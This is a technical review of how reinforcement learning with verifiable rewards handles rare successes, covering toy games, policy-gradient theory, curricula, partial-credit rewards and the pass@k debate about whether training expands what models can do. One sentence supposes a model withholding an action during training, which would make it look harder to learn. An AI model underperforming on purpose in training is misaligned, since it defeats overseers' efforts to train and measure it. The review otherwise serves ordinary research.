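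The experiment tested nine rules, each a pair of an obstacle and a default tool. A rule counted as learned if the probability of switching after two or three failures rose by more than 0.05 and by more than the measurement noise. Of the 210 runs, 138 learned no rule, 53 learned all nine, and the other 19 learned between one and eight. A run "takes off" if it learns more than half of the rules. Near the boundary between taking off and not, two runs with the same settings could have different outcomes.

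In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine rules, yet its probability of switching to it on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Successes on other rules had taught the model, roughly, to switch tools whenever the usual one fails. RLVR can therefore teach an action in a situation where no attempt has used it, provided that the same parameters control the action in other situations where attempts do succeed. The breeder's argument, applied to this rule alone, would have given the wrong answer.

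Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that this sharing also explains the all-or-nothing pattern, though they have not examined the networks' inner workings. All the obstacles follow the same scheme, so a success on any of them strengthens one shared mechanism. The more often a model switches, the more often it wins by switching, which reinforces switching further. The outcome of each run then depends on whether this feedback outpaces the steady rewards for the key.

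### The expected number of successful groups

A group of attempts can push the model toward the hammer only if at least one of them switches and wins. If a single attempt does so with probability q, the pass@k formula gives the chance that a group of N attempts contains a winning switch. Adding this chance up over all the groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups:

D = sum over groups of [1 − (1 − q)^N]

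Here q is the base model's success rate, so anyone who can measure it can calculate D before training. It differs between problems and is zero on a normal chest, because the hammer does nothing there.

For example, if q is 0.0005 on every problem, each group of 16 attempts has a 0.8% chance of at least one success, so D is about 51 for 6,400 groups. If q were a tenth as large, D would be about 5.

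To turn D into odds, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fitted a curve to the results of 400 runs. About 10 expected successful groups gave a run a one-in-ten chance of taking off, 35 gave it even odds, and 80 gave it nine chances in ten. With a little algebra, their curve becomes approximately

P(take-off) = 1 − exp(−(D/45)^1.5)

The run in the example would have about a 70% chance of taking off, and the run with a tenth of the success rate would have about a 4% chance. A tenfold drop in the base model's success rate can therefore make a skill that reinforcement learning can teach look like one that it can't.

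If each successful group had an independent chance of starting the take-off, the exponent in this formula would be 1 instead of 1.5. The higher value suggests that successes build on one another. The researchers found further support for this by splitting a fixed budget into several shorter runs, each restarted from the base model. If the chances were independent, splitting the budget would have made no difference. The budget produced a take-off for 9 of 10 base models when used in a single run, but for only 7, 5 and 3 when split into two, four and eight runs.

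Measuring q was easier in this game than it would be elsewhere because the researchers knew which action was right and could read its probability directly from the model, even when it was as low as one in 100,000. With an ordinary language model, they would have to estimate q by sampling. At q = 0.0005, seeing about ten successes would take some 20,000 attempts, a fifth of what a whole run used in this game.

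The formula is the same whatever makes q low, so if a model withheld an action during training, the count would fall just as it does when the action is rare in the corpus.

### Larger groups, repeated problems, more budget

One might expect the number of successful attempts to matter most. But with the total number of attempts fixed, larger groups did worse:

| Attempts per group | Problems in the run | Problems on which a switch can win | Runs that took off, of 10 |
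|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25,600 | about 640 | 9 |
| 16 | 6,400 | about 160 | 9 |
| 64 | 1,600 | about 40 | 3 |
| 256 | 400 | about 10 | 1 |

These runs used the level at which the switch appeared in 1 of 23 decisions in the corpus. The third column follows from the rules of the game. Only 5% of the chests are changed, and on half of those the move limit is too short for a switch after two failures. A group counts only once, however many of its attempts win, so D cannot exceed the number in this column. On the fitted curve, a run with groups of 256 therefore has at most about a 10% chance of taking off, and 1 run in 10 did. All the runs found the hammer about equally often, but with large groups the successes were concentrated in a few groups, where a second or third success added little.

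When the researchers presented the same 400 problems eight times instead of once, take-offs rose from 1 run in 10 to all 10. Anyone counting only distinct problems would have predicted no improvement. When the researchers spread 1,600 problems over four times as many steps, without repeats, take-offs stayed at 6 runs in 10, so the extra steps were not the reason for the improvement.

Repetition helped more than the formula predicts. In a test with groups of 4, D stayed the same while each problem appeared 1, 4, 8, 32 or 64 times. The formula predicted about 6 take-offs out of 10 every time, but the results were 6, 6, 8, 10 and 10. The formula uses the base model's success rate for the whole run, but the real rate rises on problems the model has practised. After 100 steps, the success rate had grown sixfold on problems seen eight times and 2.5-fold on problems that never appeared in training,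 so the models were not just memorising.

The researchers also returned to the switch that appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, which no run had learned. The formula gives a run about even odds of learning it with four times the original budget, and most runs should succeed with eight times. Of 20 runs with eight times the budget, 15 learned the switch, compared with a prediction of 15.1. For a switch ten times rarer, even odds would take about 40 times the original budget.

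If quadrupling the budget gives a run even odds of taking off, the original budget gave it about 9 expected successful groups and a chance of around 8%. It would not have been surprising if two or three of the 30 runs at that level had taken off, so luck was partly why none did. The other 60 of the 90 failures, at the two rarer levels, are better evidence that the behaviour is unreachable, but only with that budget.

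Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues changed the training method in twelve ways and repeated seven of the tests each time. In every case, the count of successful groups predicted take-off better than counts of attempts or of distinct problems. A lower learning rate, or plain gradient descent instead of the usual optimiser, doubled or tripled the number of groups needed. Model size made no detectable difference between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters.

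Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation raised the number needed by about half, even though Tajwar and colleagues show that this division gives rare successes more weight. It also gives rare failures more weight, and in a game where the key usually works, some of those failures come from attempts that switched to the hammer on a normal chest. This may be why the division did not help.

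### Limits of the toy game

The threshold of 35 applies only to this game and this training method. The researchers tried to predict one training method's results from a fit to the others. They succeeded for settings within the fitted range but failed outside it, such as at lower learning rates or new model sizes. The researchers studied only GRPO and one kind of decision, and the games use a language of 108 words.

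They also started work on OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model with an ordinary pretraining corpus. On single decisions it behaved as expected, switching less readily when the default tool was more familiar. But it won only 60% of whole games in the normal version, usually failing because its reply was not a valid move, so they could not run the same training on it.

The sum includes successes on every kind of obstacle, which makes sense in this game because a success on one kind helps with all the others. If a training run covered ten unrelated skills, their combined successes would predict nothing about any one of them. Someone applying the count to a real model would need to know in advance which problems call for the same skill, and people often do the training run to find that out.

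### The price of a rare answer in rewards

Theorists have proved more general results about rare successes for models simple enough to analyse. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, consider a model that writes a response of N tokens, each from a vocabulary of k. Training changes only the last layer, which is linear. Each prompt has exactly one correct response. They also assume that some setting of the trainable weights, scaled to length 1, gives every correct next token a score at least γ higher than any other token. This means the model can express the correct answers, and the question is how much training it takes to reach them.

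Their answer depends on what they call the base model's likelihood quantile, Q(ε). If all prompts are ranked by the probability that the base model answers them correctly, Q(ε) is the probability at the point that cuts off the lowest fraction ε. For example, if the model answers correctly with probability 10⁻¹² on a tenth of the prompts and 0.2 on the rest, Q(0.05) is 10⁻¹² and Q(0.15) is 0.2.

Suppose that after each response, training learns only whether the whole response is right. To bring the average error down to ε, a variant of policy gradient (the family of methods that includes REINFORCE and GRPO) then needs about

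(1/Q(ε) + 1/ε) / γ²

reward queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. A reward query is one check of one response. In the example, reducing the error to 15% takes on the order of 12/γ² checks, and reducing it to 5% takes about a trillion/γ². The first term never needs to exceed k^N, because guessing at random would find the answer in about that many tries.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove that for any algorithm with access to the base model and to rewards for complete responses, there is a problem satisfying their assumptions on which the algorithm needs nearly this many checks. This bound applies to reward queries, and the algorithm has to generate at least as many responses. It doesn't apply to the number of different prompts, since about 1/(γ²ε) are enough if the algorithm may try each prompt many times.

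Better pretraining does not remove the barrier in the worst case. With fewer than roughly 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples, there are problems on which no supervised method raises Q(ε) above the level of random guessing. With many more examples, ordinary supervised training already brings the error down to about ε, leaving little for the rewards to improve.

In an experiment with such a model, responses were 128 tokens long with a vocabulary of 32, and prompts came from 32 clusters. After pretraining, the probability of a correct response was below 10⁻¹² for four of the clusters. It was still near zero after 4,000 steps of policy gradient with batches of 1,024, while clusters that started with higher probabilities improved. The four clusters also improved when the researchers used a process reward, which checks the response after every token. A random guess gets the next token right about once in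 32 tries, so building a response token by token takes on the order of 128 × 32 = 4,096 tries, while guessing it all at once would take about 10¹⁹³. Like other dense rewards, a process reward requires a checker that can recognise a correct beginning.

The lower bound concerns the worst case, in which success on some prompts helps little with others. In the locked-chest game, such success helped so much that one rule needed no successes of its own. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that rewards will teach what the base model almost never does, but they may still teach it in a particular case.

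Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also looked for the barrier in a real model. They sampled 64 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B and from its base model, and each model failed all 64 attempts on some problems. They take this as a sign that further training did not extend what the model could do. But 64 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of almost 5%, far above any rate that would count as out of reach under the theorem.

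### Cheap in rewards, expensive in samples

Checking a response can take much more effort than generating it if a person has to do the checking. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count the two separately. They conclude that good coverage in the base model is necessary for fast computation, but not for efficient use of rewards.

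In their setting, every response has d numerical features, and training can adjust how strongly each feature raises or lowers a response's probability. The aim is to maximise the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, which measures how far the trained model's probability distribution has moved from the base model's. They measure coverage by a coefficient C, the largest factor by which the best policy under this aim raises the probability of any response over the base model, so a large C means poor coverage.

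The lower bound applies to any algorithm that checks fewer than an eighth of all possible responses. With enough features, such an algorithm must in the worst case draw a number of samples at least proportional to C or e^(1/(2β)), whichever is smaller. This also sets a minimum on its computation. The proof uses a case with a single good response among many. An algorithm can search every direction the weights might point, which takes time exponential in d, or sample from the base model until the good response appears, which takes about C draws.

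Foster and colleagues give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that comes close to this bound while using few rewards. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model but obtains rewards only for pairs whose features differ enough from those already checked. The number of samples grows with C, but the number of rewards depends on the number of features and the accuracy required.

This is consistent with the previous result, in which rare answers took many reward evaluations to find, because the two results rest on different assumptions about how much can be learned from each reward. Foster and colleagues assume that differences in reward are a linear function of the features, so the reward for a mediocre response also helps to estimate the rewards of untried responses. If the reward is 1 for a single correct response and 0 for everything else, a failure rules out one response and provides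 almost no other information.

The KL penalty also limits how rare a behaviour this theory covers. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under the penalty can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 for β = 0.1. A response that starts at one in a trillion would still end up at no more than about 2 in 100 million. An algorithm could therefore fully meet its target without ever producing that response in practice.

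### When training loses a good answer

So far the obstacle has been a base model that rarely succeeds. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that training can also fail when the base model succeeds often, because the probability of the best response can drop during training. They call this coverage collapse.

A small example shows how it starts. Suppose a model gives probability 0.2 to the best response, which earns a reward of 1, and 0.6 to a good response, which earns 0.9. It spreads the remaining 0.2 thinly over many worthless responses that earn nothing. The average reward is 0.2 + 0.54 = 0.74. If every response has its own logit, the slope of the average reward in that logit is

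(probability of the response) × (its reward − the average reward)

The product is 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052 for the best response and 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096 for the good one, so the good response's logit rises almost twice as fast. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the best response becomes slightly less likely even though the average reward goes up.

Huang and colleagues construct a case in which this loss becomes enormous. It has a single prompt, and the base model needs at most six attempts, on average, to produce a best response. REINFORCE uses exact gradients rather than sampled estimates. The probability of the best response still falls until finding it would take exp(c/√ε) attempts, where c is a constant and ε is how close the average reward must finally get to its maximum. The probability then recovers, but the number of gradient steps is at least proportional to the same exponential.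 A KL penalty toward the base model doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-perfect policy is too weak to stop the early loss.

This bound applies to the number of gradient steps on one constructed problem. It is also weaker than "exponentially slow" might suggest, because the policy may be only slightly more than ε short of the best reward during the slow period, and the exponential is large only when ε is small.

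The collapse also can't happen this way with a single prompt and a pass-or-fail reward, because the average reward is then the probability of a correct response, and a small step up the exact gradient can't lower it. It requires graded rewards, as in the example, or several prompts that share parameters. A reward with partial credit can therefore draw probability away from the best response, even though it provides a signal where a sparse reward provides none.

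Collapse would also make the count of successful groups misleading, because the count is calculated as if the success rate stayed at the base model's level for the whole run. This was roughly true in the locked-chest game, where the chance of a winning switch on separate test problems had fallen to 0.7 of its starting value after 100 steps in runs without repeated problems. In the constructed case, an estimate based on the starting rate would be wrong by an exponential factor.

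The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose is to reset the reference. They keep the model close to a reference policy with a strong KL penalty, train for a while, make the current model the new reference and repeat. If each round reached its optimum exactly, then after t rounds the probability of a response would be proportional to

(its base probability) × exp(tηr)

where r is its reward and η is larger when the penalty is weaker. The best response then never loses ground. If it earns 1 and everything else earns 0, its logit rises by η every round, however rare it is. With η = 1, a response with a starting probability of one in a million would reach one half after about 14 rounds. In the one-logit model, supervised training took about 15 units of time for the same climb.

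But each round has to find its optimum from samples, so rarity again increases the amount of training needed. For models that train only a linear layer, with rewards linear in the same features, Huang and colleagues prove that a simplified version of PPO (a widely used relative of GRPO) with resets gets within ε of the best reward. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of gradient steps it needs is proportional to C_base/ε³, where C_base is the average over prompts of 1/p, and p is the base model's probability of giving a best response. The number of samples is larger by a factor that grows with the number of features. C_base is 6 or less in the constructed case, where plain REINFORCE would need exponentially many steps. If one prompt in a hundred has a p of one in a million, C_base is at least 10,000. If p is zero for any prompt that can come up, C_base is infinite and the guarantee sets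 no limit on the number of steps.

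## Tasks on which the starting model never earns a reward

In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated the evolution of organisms with 20 genes, each of which determines whether one connection in a small neural network is present. Only one of the 1,048,576 possible combinations is useful, and having 19 of the 20 genes right is worth no more than having none right. With 1,000 random organisms per generation, the good combination would take about a thousand generations to appear, and mating would then probably break it up.

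Hinton and Nowlan added a third version of each gene, which leaves the connection undecided. During its life, an organism tries up to 1,000 random settings of its undecided connections and stops if it finds the good combination. The number of offspring it can expect is proportional to

1 + 19n/1000

where n is the number of tries it had left. Offspring inherit the genes but not the settings that the parent found.

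An organism with ten right genes and ten undecided ones has a 62% chance of finding the combination in 1,000 tries. One with only five undecided needs about 32 tries and can expect around 19 times as many offspring as an organism that never succeeds. Each additional right gene makes success faster, so selection can improve the genes step by step. In the simulation, the wrong versions of the genes almost disappeared within 50 generations. Many genes stayed undecided because learning set the last few connections so quickly that having the right genes for them gave little advantage.

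Lifetime learning gives partial credit only for undecided genes. An organism with 19 correct genes and one wrong one gets no credit. The simulation also depended on an organism finding the correct combination early. The first generation makes a million tries, about one for every combination, so about one organism should succeed every two generations. With 40 genes instead of 20, the same population would need at least a million generations.

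### Ten arms of ten nodes

Reinforcement learning from sampled attempts also needs a first success. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied what happens without one, on the star-graph task that Frydenlund used for supervised training. The model again must write out the path from the centre of the star to the end of one arm, but here it may reason in writing first. The hard version has ten arms of ten nodes each. The reward is 1 for exactly the right path and 0 for anything else.

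The starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never succeeded. A model that picked an arm at random and copied it out correctly would succeed one time in ten, so this model probably could not reliably follow even one arm.

They trained it with four algorithms:

- Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.
- VinePPO completes each attempt several times from the points before and after every reasoning step, and credits the step with the change in the success rate.
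- Progress Rewards work in a similar way, but another model, called the prover, writes the completions.
- Best-of-N fine-tuning aims for at least one success among N attempts, in the hope of making the attempts more varied.

The model never earned a reward with any of the four methods, although Prakash and Buvanesh ran VinePPO and Progress Rewards about five times as long as the other two. On graphs with three arms of three nodes, where the starting model succeeded about 20% of the time, the model learned the task with all four methods.

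VinePPO credits individual steps, as a dense reward does, but it calculates that credit from final successes. If every completion fails both before and after a step, that step's credit is zero. In best-of-N fine-tuning, the penalties for failed attempts grow very large when nearly all attempts fail, and they drove the model to repeat the same characters. The method failed even on graphs with five arms of five nodes, which plain Dr. GRPO can learn.

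The failure of Progress Rewards is more surprising, because Prakash and Buvanesh also tried provers that could already solve the hard graphs (with success rates of about 65% and 85%). These provers gave non-zero credit to at least half of the steps, but the trained model still ended up repeating characters. The researchers suspect that the provers were too different from the model in training. A step that helps a capable prover may not help a model that can't continue from it. So a varied reward is not enough if the variation doesn't lead towards something the model can do.

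### Adding easier graphs

Changing the training problems worked after changes to the algorithm had failed. The table gives the results of Dr. GRPO with different mixtures of problems, combined in equal proportions.

| Graphs in training | Result on ten arms of ten nodes |
|---|---|
| Ten arms of ten only | no success |
| Five arms of five only | about 65% |
| Ten arms of ten, five arms of five | about 85% |
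| Ten arms of ten, two arms of five | no improvement |
| Ten arms of ten, five arms of two | no improvement |
| All four kinds | learned |

Training on the smaller graphs alone (second row) accounts for most of the effect. It produced a model that solved most of the hard graphs without ever being rewarded on one. The model learned on the smaller graphs to follow an arm, back up and try the next, and once it could do that, it began to solve hard graphs too. Similarly, in the locked-chest game, a model learned from its successes on other obstacles to switch tools on one where it had never tried switching.

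The two mixtures that failed taught habits that do not carry over. With two-arm graphs, the model learned to check two arms and then commit to an answer. Checking two arms out of ten would find the right one a fifth of the time, so the model was presumably also getting lost on the longer arms. With arms of two nodes, the model could find the answer with a single look at the list of connections, and it never learned to backtrack.

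Prakash and Buvanesh recommend including problems of every available difficulty, because it is hard to tell in advance which easier ones will teach the right behaviour. Their evidence comes from one small model on one artificial task. The method also requires some version of the task on which the model already sometimes succeeds.

### Partial credit for programs

Programming allows another approach, because a program that fails overall may still pass some of its tests. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a small programming language based on *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. No model could have seen programs in this language during pretraining. In one family of problems, the program must accept exactly the tapes that contain a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

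The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. Training with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise made no progress. Training then used the share of tests passed as the reward. This share rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test.

But when Sun and colleagues switched the model back to the pass-or-fail reward after this warm-up, it eventually learned the task. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its programs passed every test. Then the rate rose sharply, and the final model solved the whole family. They call this grokking, a term for sudden improvement after a long plateau.

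The warm-up reward was probably not enough because of how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose that in a group of 16 programs one passes every test, ten pass 90% of them and five pass half. The correct program gets an advantage of about +1.1 and each of the ten near misses gets about +0.6, so the near misses' combined advantage is more than five times that of the correct program. Under a pass-or-fail reward, only the correct program would get a positive advantage. In most groups no program is correct, and the warm-up reward then favours whichever programs pass the most tests, which they can do without the right idea. For example, a program that rejects every tape passes all the tests in which rejection is correct.

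So the warm-up probably helped by making complete solutions slightly less rare. Each training step used 768 attempts, so at a success rate of 0.01% the model would produce a complete solution about once every 13 steps, which would give it a little to learn from.

It is less certain that the starting model's success rate was zero. All 12,800 attempts on the test problems failed, which puts the average rate below about 1 in 4,300. That bound is higher than 0.01%, so this test could not distinguish the starting model from the one after the warm-up. The failure of direct training is better evidence that the warm-up made a difference.

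Saving successful programs and reusing them in later steps made the sudden rise happen earlier, though the model then converged more slowly. Adding the failed tests to the model's context and letting it try again also led to an earlier rise, but made training less stable.

The warm-up failed on a harder family of tasks in the same language. The share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and no program passed all of them. Sun and colleagues conclude that whether the method works depends on the model's capacity and the difficulty of the family.

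They also tried easier problems in place of partial credit. After training on some basic families of problems, the model trained on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. One required programs to recognise repeating patterns of colours, and the other required them to read the colours as a binary number and compare it with a threshold. Only the model trained on patterns later learned the target family, which also involves finding a pattern. As with the graphs, the easier problems led to the target only when they required the same skill.

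In a further experiment, the researchers trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Complications such as a moving box or gravity appeared only in separate training problems. After training, the model solved 60 to 70% of problems that combined two complications, up from almost none. It still failed nearly all problems with qualitatively new motion, such as starting conditions that make a ball retrace the same path forever.

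### What a graded reward can miss

The film quotation experiment shows how much depends on the way a reward grades partial success. Clay and colleagues scored each output by

reward = max(0, 1 − D/n)

where D is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the output into the quotation and n is the length of the longer of the two. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%. Clay and colleagues describe its training with the sparse reward as a complete failure, but that run still reached 10%, so the distance reward did about five times as well. The smaller Qwen2-1.5B went from 0.31% to 0.7% with the sparse reward and to 7% with the distance reward.

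Qwen3-8B stayed at zero under both the sparse reward and the distance reward. The distance reward may have given it little useful direction. The quotation has 68 characters, so an output of 500 characters can't earn more than 0.14, and the easiest way to improve is to write less. The distance reward also gives little incentive to fix small errors, since an output with one wrong letter already earns over 0.98. This may be why a copy of Qwen3-1.7B that had already learned the quotation did worse on exact matches with the distance reward than with the sparse one.

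For the AIME problem, the researchers tried to avoid this second difficulty by making later steps worth more. The five components of a solution earned 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, and the correct answer of 117 earned 1. The answer 118, which results from counting one solution twice, earned 0.6. The version of the model trained away from the right answer never solved the problem, but its average reward reached about 0.6. The five components also add up to 0.6, so this model was earning nearly all the reward available without the answer 117, and more training on partial credit could hardly have helped it.

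### A few dozen worked solutions

These remedies differ in how much they reveal about the answer. Easier graphs contain no information about the path through any hard graph. The share of tests passed uses the same tests as the pass-or-fail reward, so the trainer needs to know nothing more about the solution, although each attempt yields more information about it. The edit distance likewise requires only the quotation, which the sparse reward also requires. The five AIME components reveal more because they come from a solution. Training the model on worked solutions reveals even more, because it supplies the successful attempts that the model failed to produce.

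Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used worked solutions sparingly. They trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, in three rounds. Each round had three stages:

1. They sampled up to 256 attempts at every training problem and sorted the problems by how soon the first correct answer appeared.
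2. A teacher model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 problems. Some of these the model had solved only after many attempts, and others it had not solved at all. The model then trained on these solutions by supervised training.
3. It trained with GRPO on a range of problems chosen according to the sorting, so that enough of them would produce mixed groups.

Cai and colleagues tracked the training problems of three models. The number unsolved within 256 attempts fell from 61 to 51 for the first model, from 113 to 45 for the second and from 88 to 48 for the third. These are net figures. For the first model, 21 problems became solvable and 11 others stopped being solvable. The net figures are safer to rely on than counts of newly solvable problems, because even an unchanged model will by luck solve some problems on a second test after failing them 256 times.

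Results on the training problems may overstate how well the method works. For the model whose number of unsolved problems fell from 113 to 45, the teacher had written solutions to 60 unsolved problems over the three rounds, so the model had seen how to do many of them. The test problems are more informative because the teacher wrote no solutions to them. Across all five models, the number of unsolved test problems fell from 538 to 350. The improvement may be smaller than this, though, because Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was counted as having 86 unsolved problems before training, while its benchmark scores imply 53.

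The problems left unsolved in this study may also have been within the model's reach. Cai and colleagues calculate that 256 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1.2%. At a rate close to that, enough groups would contain both successes and failures for ordinary RLVR to make some progress. Their main comparison is with ordinary RLVR, which had neither the teacher's solutions nor the repeated sorting of problems, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The results suggest that a few dozen solutions can help a model with problems nobody showed it how to solve, but they are weaker evidence that it could not have learned to solve them otherwise.

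### How large a step in difficulty

Moderately easier problems help more than very easy ones, because a model can master the very easy ones long before it can solve the hard task. Suppose a task is a chain of steps and a model gets each step right 99% of the time. It completes a chain of 10 steps 90% of the time and a chain of 20 steps 82% of the time, but a chain of 1,000 steps only about once in 23,000 attempts. To complete 1,000 steps a third of the time, it needs to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. At that accuracy it already completes 99% of the 10-step chains, so it can learn little more from them.

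Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) developed this idea into a theory in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. Their task starts from one of d possible states and applies a list of operations in order. A one-layer transformer can already apply a single operation, but it has to learn which operation in the list to attend to at each step. The reward depends only on the final state.

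With long chains alone, the untrained model reaches the right final state about once in d attempts, by luck. Nearly all of these successes come from wrong sequences of operations, so rewarding them does not favour the right sequence. The gradient provably shrinks exponentially as the chain gets longer. This holds even with exact gradients, so sampling more attempts would not help. Supervised training on every intermediate state avoids the problem, much as writing out running parities does.

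Mixing chains of different lengths also avoids it. Suppose that each length in the mixture is R times the one before. The model masters the shortest chains first, and continued training on them keeps sharpening its attention, which eventually makes the next length learnable. No one has to put the problems in order. The time this takes depends on R. If R is very large, the plateau between mastering one length and making visible progress on the next grows like d^(C − 1), where C is a constant of the pretrained network. If R is moderate, it grows no faster than

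d^((1 − C/(C + R))C − 1)

with the same other factors in both cases. For C = 10, the exponent is 9 for very large jumps, 4 for R = 10 and 0.67 for R = 2. With large jumps, progress on the next length is also sudden when it comes, as in the Manufactoria experiment. The researchers saw both patterns when they trained models on multiplication. A gradual range of digit lengths gave steady progress, while large gaps led to long delays or to no progress on the longer numbers.

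The graph experiment partly fits this theory, since a graph with five arms of five nodes has half as many arms as one with ten arms of ten, and each arm is half as long. But in the theory, problems of every length require the same skill, so the theory can't explain why a family of pattern problems prepared a model for the target task when a family of number problems of similar difficulty did not.

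### Rewards for lucky reasoning

A model can earn rewards often and still learn nothing useful from them. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse a model that chooses one of several operations at each step of its reasoning and gets a reward only for the final answer. They show that training makes a choice more likely if the ratio

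(chance of success when the model makes this choice) / (chance of success when it does not)

is above 1, and less likely if the ratio is below 1. Whether the choice is correct matters only through this ratio.

In a hidden parity task over d bits, the model decides whether to include each bit, at first at random. About half of all attempts earn a reward by luck. A correct decision about one bit helps only if the other d − 1 decisions are also correct, so it makes success only 1 + 1/2^(d − 1) times as likely as a wrong decision does. For 20 bits, that factor is about 1.000002, so the rewards barely distinguish correct decisions from wrong ones.

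The ratio can also favour the wrong choice. In the researchers' example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. The answer "1, 1" is always correct, "2, 2" is correct only when the prompt is 1, and any other answer is wrong. Let p be the probability that the model writes a 1 at each step. If it starts with a 1, it succeeds with probability p. If it starts with a 2, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2, because the second digit must also be a 2 and the prompt must be 1. Starting with a 1, the correct choice, therefore has the advantage only if p is greater than 1/3.

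Barzilai and colleagues prove that training settles on "1, 1" and a perfect score if p starts above 1/3, and on "2, 2" and a score of one half if p starts below 1/3. For example, a model that starts with p = 0.25 earns a reward on about 34% of attempts. During training its score rises to 50%, while the probability of the correct answer falls towards zero. Someone watching only the reward curve could not detect this fall until the curve levelled off.

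The trap depends on the assumption that the model's choices do not vary with the prompt. A real language model could learn to write "2, 2" after one prompt and "1, 1" after the other, which would also earn a perfect score. The trap also depends on how often wrong reasoning gives a right answer. If "2, 2" were correct for only a tenth of prompts, the same calculation would give a threshold of 1/11 instead of 1/3. A weak model should therefore be less likely to fall into the trap on problems with many possible answers than on yes-or-no questions, where wrong reasoning often gives the right answer.

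## Mathematical reasoning and the pass@k dispute

Mathematics is the best-known success of RLVR. On an ordinary set of problems, the starting model solves some often, some rarely and some apparently never. After training, it solves many more at the first attempt. Researchers disagree about what has changed. Some think training only makes the model find solutions more often that it could already find, which they call sharpening. Others think training can also expand the set of problems the model can solve.

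If training only sharpens what the model can already do, the starting model's pass@k should catch up with the trained model's once k, the number of attempts at each problem, is large enough. The trained model should stay ahead however large k becomes if training expands what the model can do.

### The base model catches up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with copies trained by RLVR. The base models included Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Most of the copies were trained using GRPO with a reward for correct answers only. The researchers tested both on six sets of mathematics problems, from school word problems to AIME 2024, with k as high as 1,024.

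The trained models scored higher than the base models at k = 1, but the base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, one of the harder problem sets, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Models from two stronger training recipes, one of them DAPO, started up to 30 points ahead but also lost their lead. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures.

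They also ran their own training with six different algorithms. In every case, the trained model's solve rate with one attempt was over 40 percentage points lower than the base model's with 256 attempts. During training, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model, and that the base model's abilities limit it. Part of their evidence is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text, with lower values meaning better prediction. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave every token a probability of one, and 2 means it gave each token a probability of one half on (geometric) average. For two AIME problems, they measured the base model's perplexity on the trained model's responses. The values fell at the low end of the range for the base model's own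 responses, so the trained model's responses were of a sort the base model tends to write.

But perplexity averages over all the tokens, so it can be low even when a response contains some very unlikely ones. If 4% of the tokens in a response had a probability of 0.1 each and the rest were certain, its perplexity would be only 1.10. In a response of 1,000 tokens, the base model would make all 40 of those unlikely choices together about once in 10⁴⁰ attempts. Any particular long response is improbable, and the base model may reach the same answer with other wordings, but a low perplexity doesn't show that it would do so in a realistic number of attempts.

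Sharpening also doesn't explain why the curves cross. Suppose training made every correct response to a problem 100 times as likely relative to the incorrect ones. A success rate of 0.1% would become 9%, and no problem would become harder, so the trained model could not fall behind the base model at any k. Something else must cause the losses. Updates from other problems may lower success rates through shared parameters, or correct answers that are missing from a group may lose probability, as Plyusov and colleagues showed. A trained model could therefore lose the ability to solve some problems and still have learned to solve new ones, but an average over all problems would not show this.

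### Gains and losses after prolonged training

The best-known evidence for expansion is ProRL, a training method published by Liu, Diao and colleagues in 2025. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time. To keep its attempts varied, they used a KL penalty and periodically reset the reference model, which is the remedy for coverage collapse described earlier. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) summarises the claim that the trained model produced solutions that sampling from the starting model did not reach, and that it gained most where the starting model had struggled.

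In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of ProRL and several other trained models. Four of the eight researchers had also worked on ProRL. They gave each trained model and its starting model the same number of attempts at each problem, up to 8,192 in mathematics, and recorded which problems each model solved at least once. The problems also covered science, programming, logic and factual questions, but the OLMo comparison used only mathematics, with 256 attempts at each problem.

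| Trained model | Solved by both models | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
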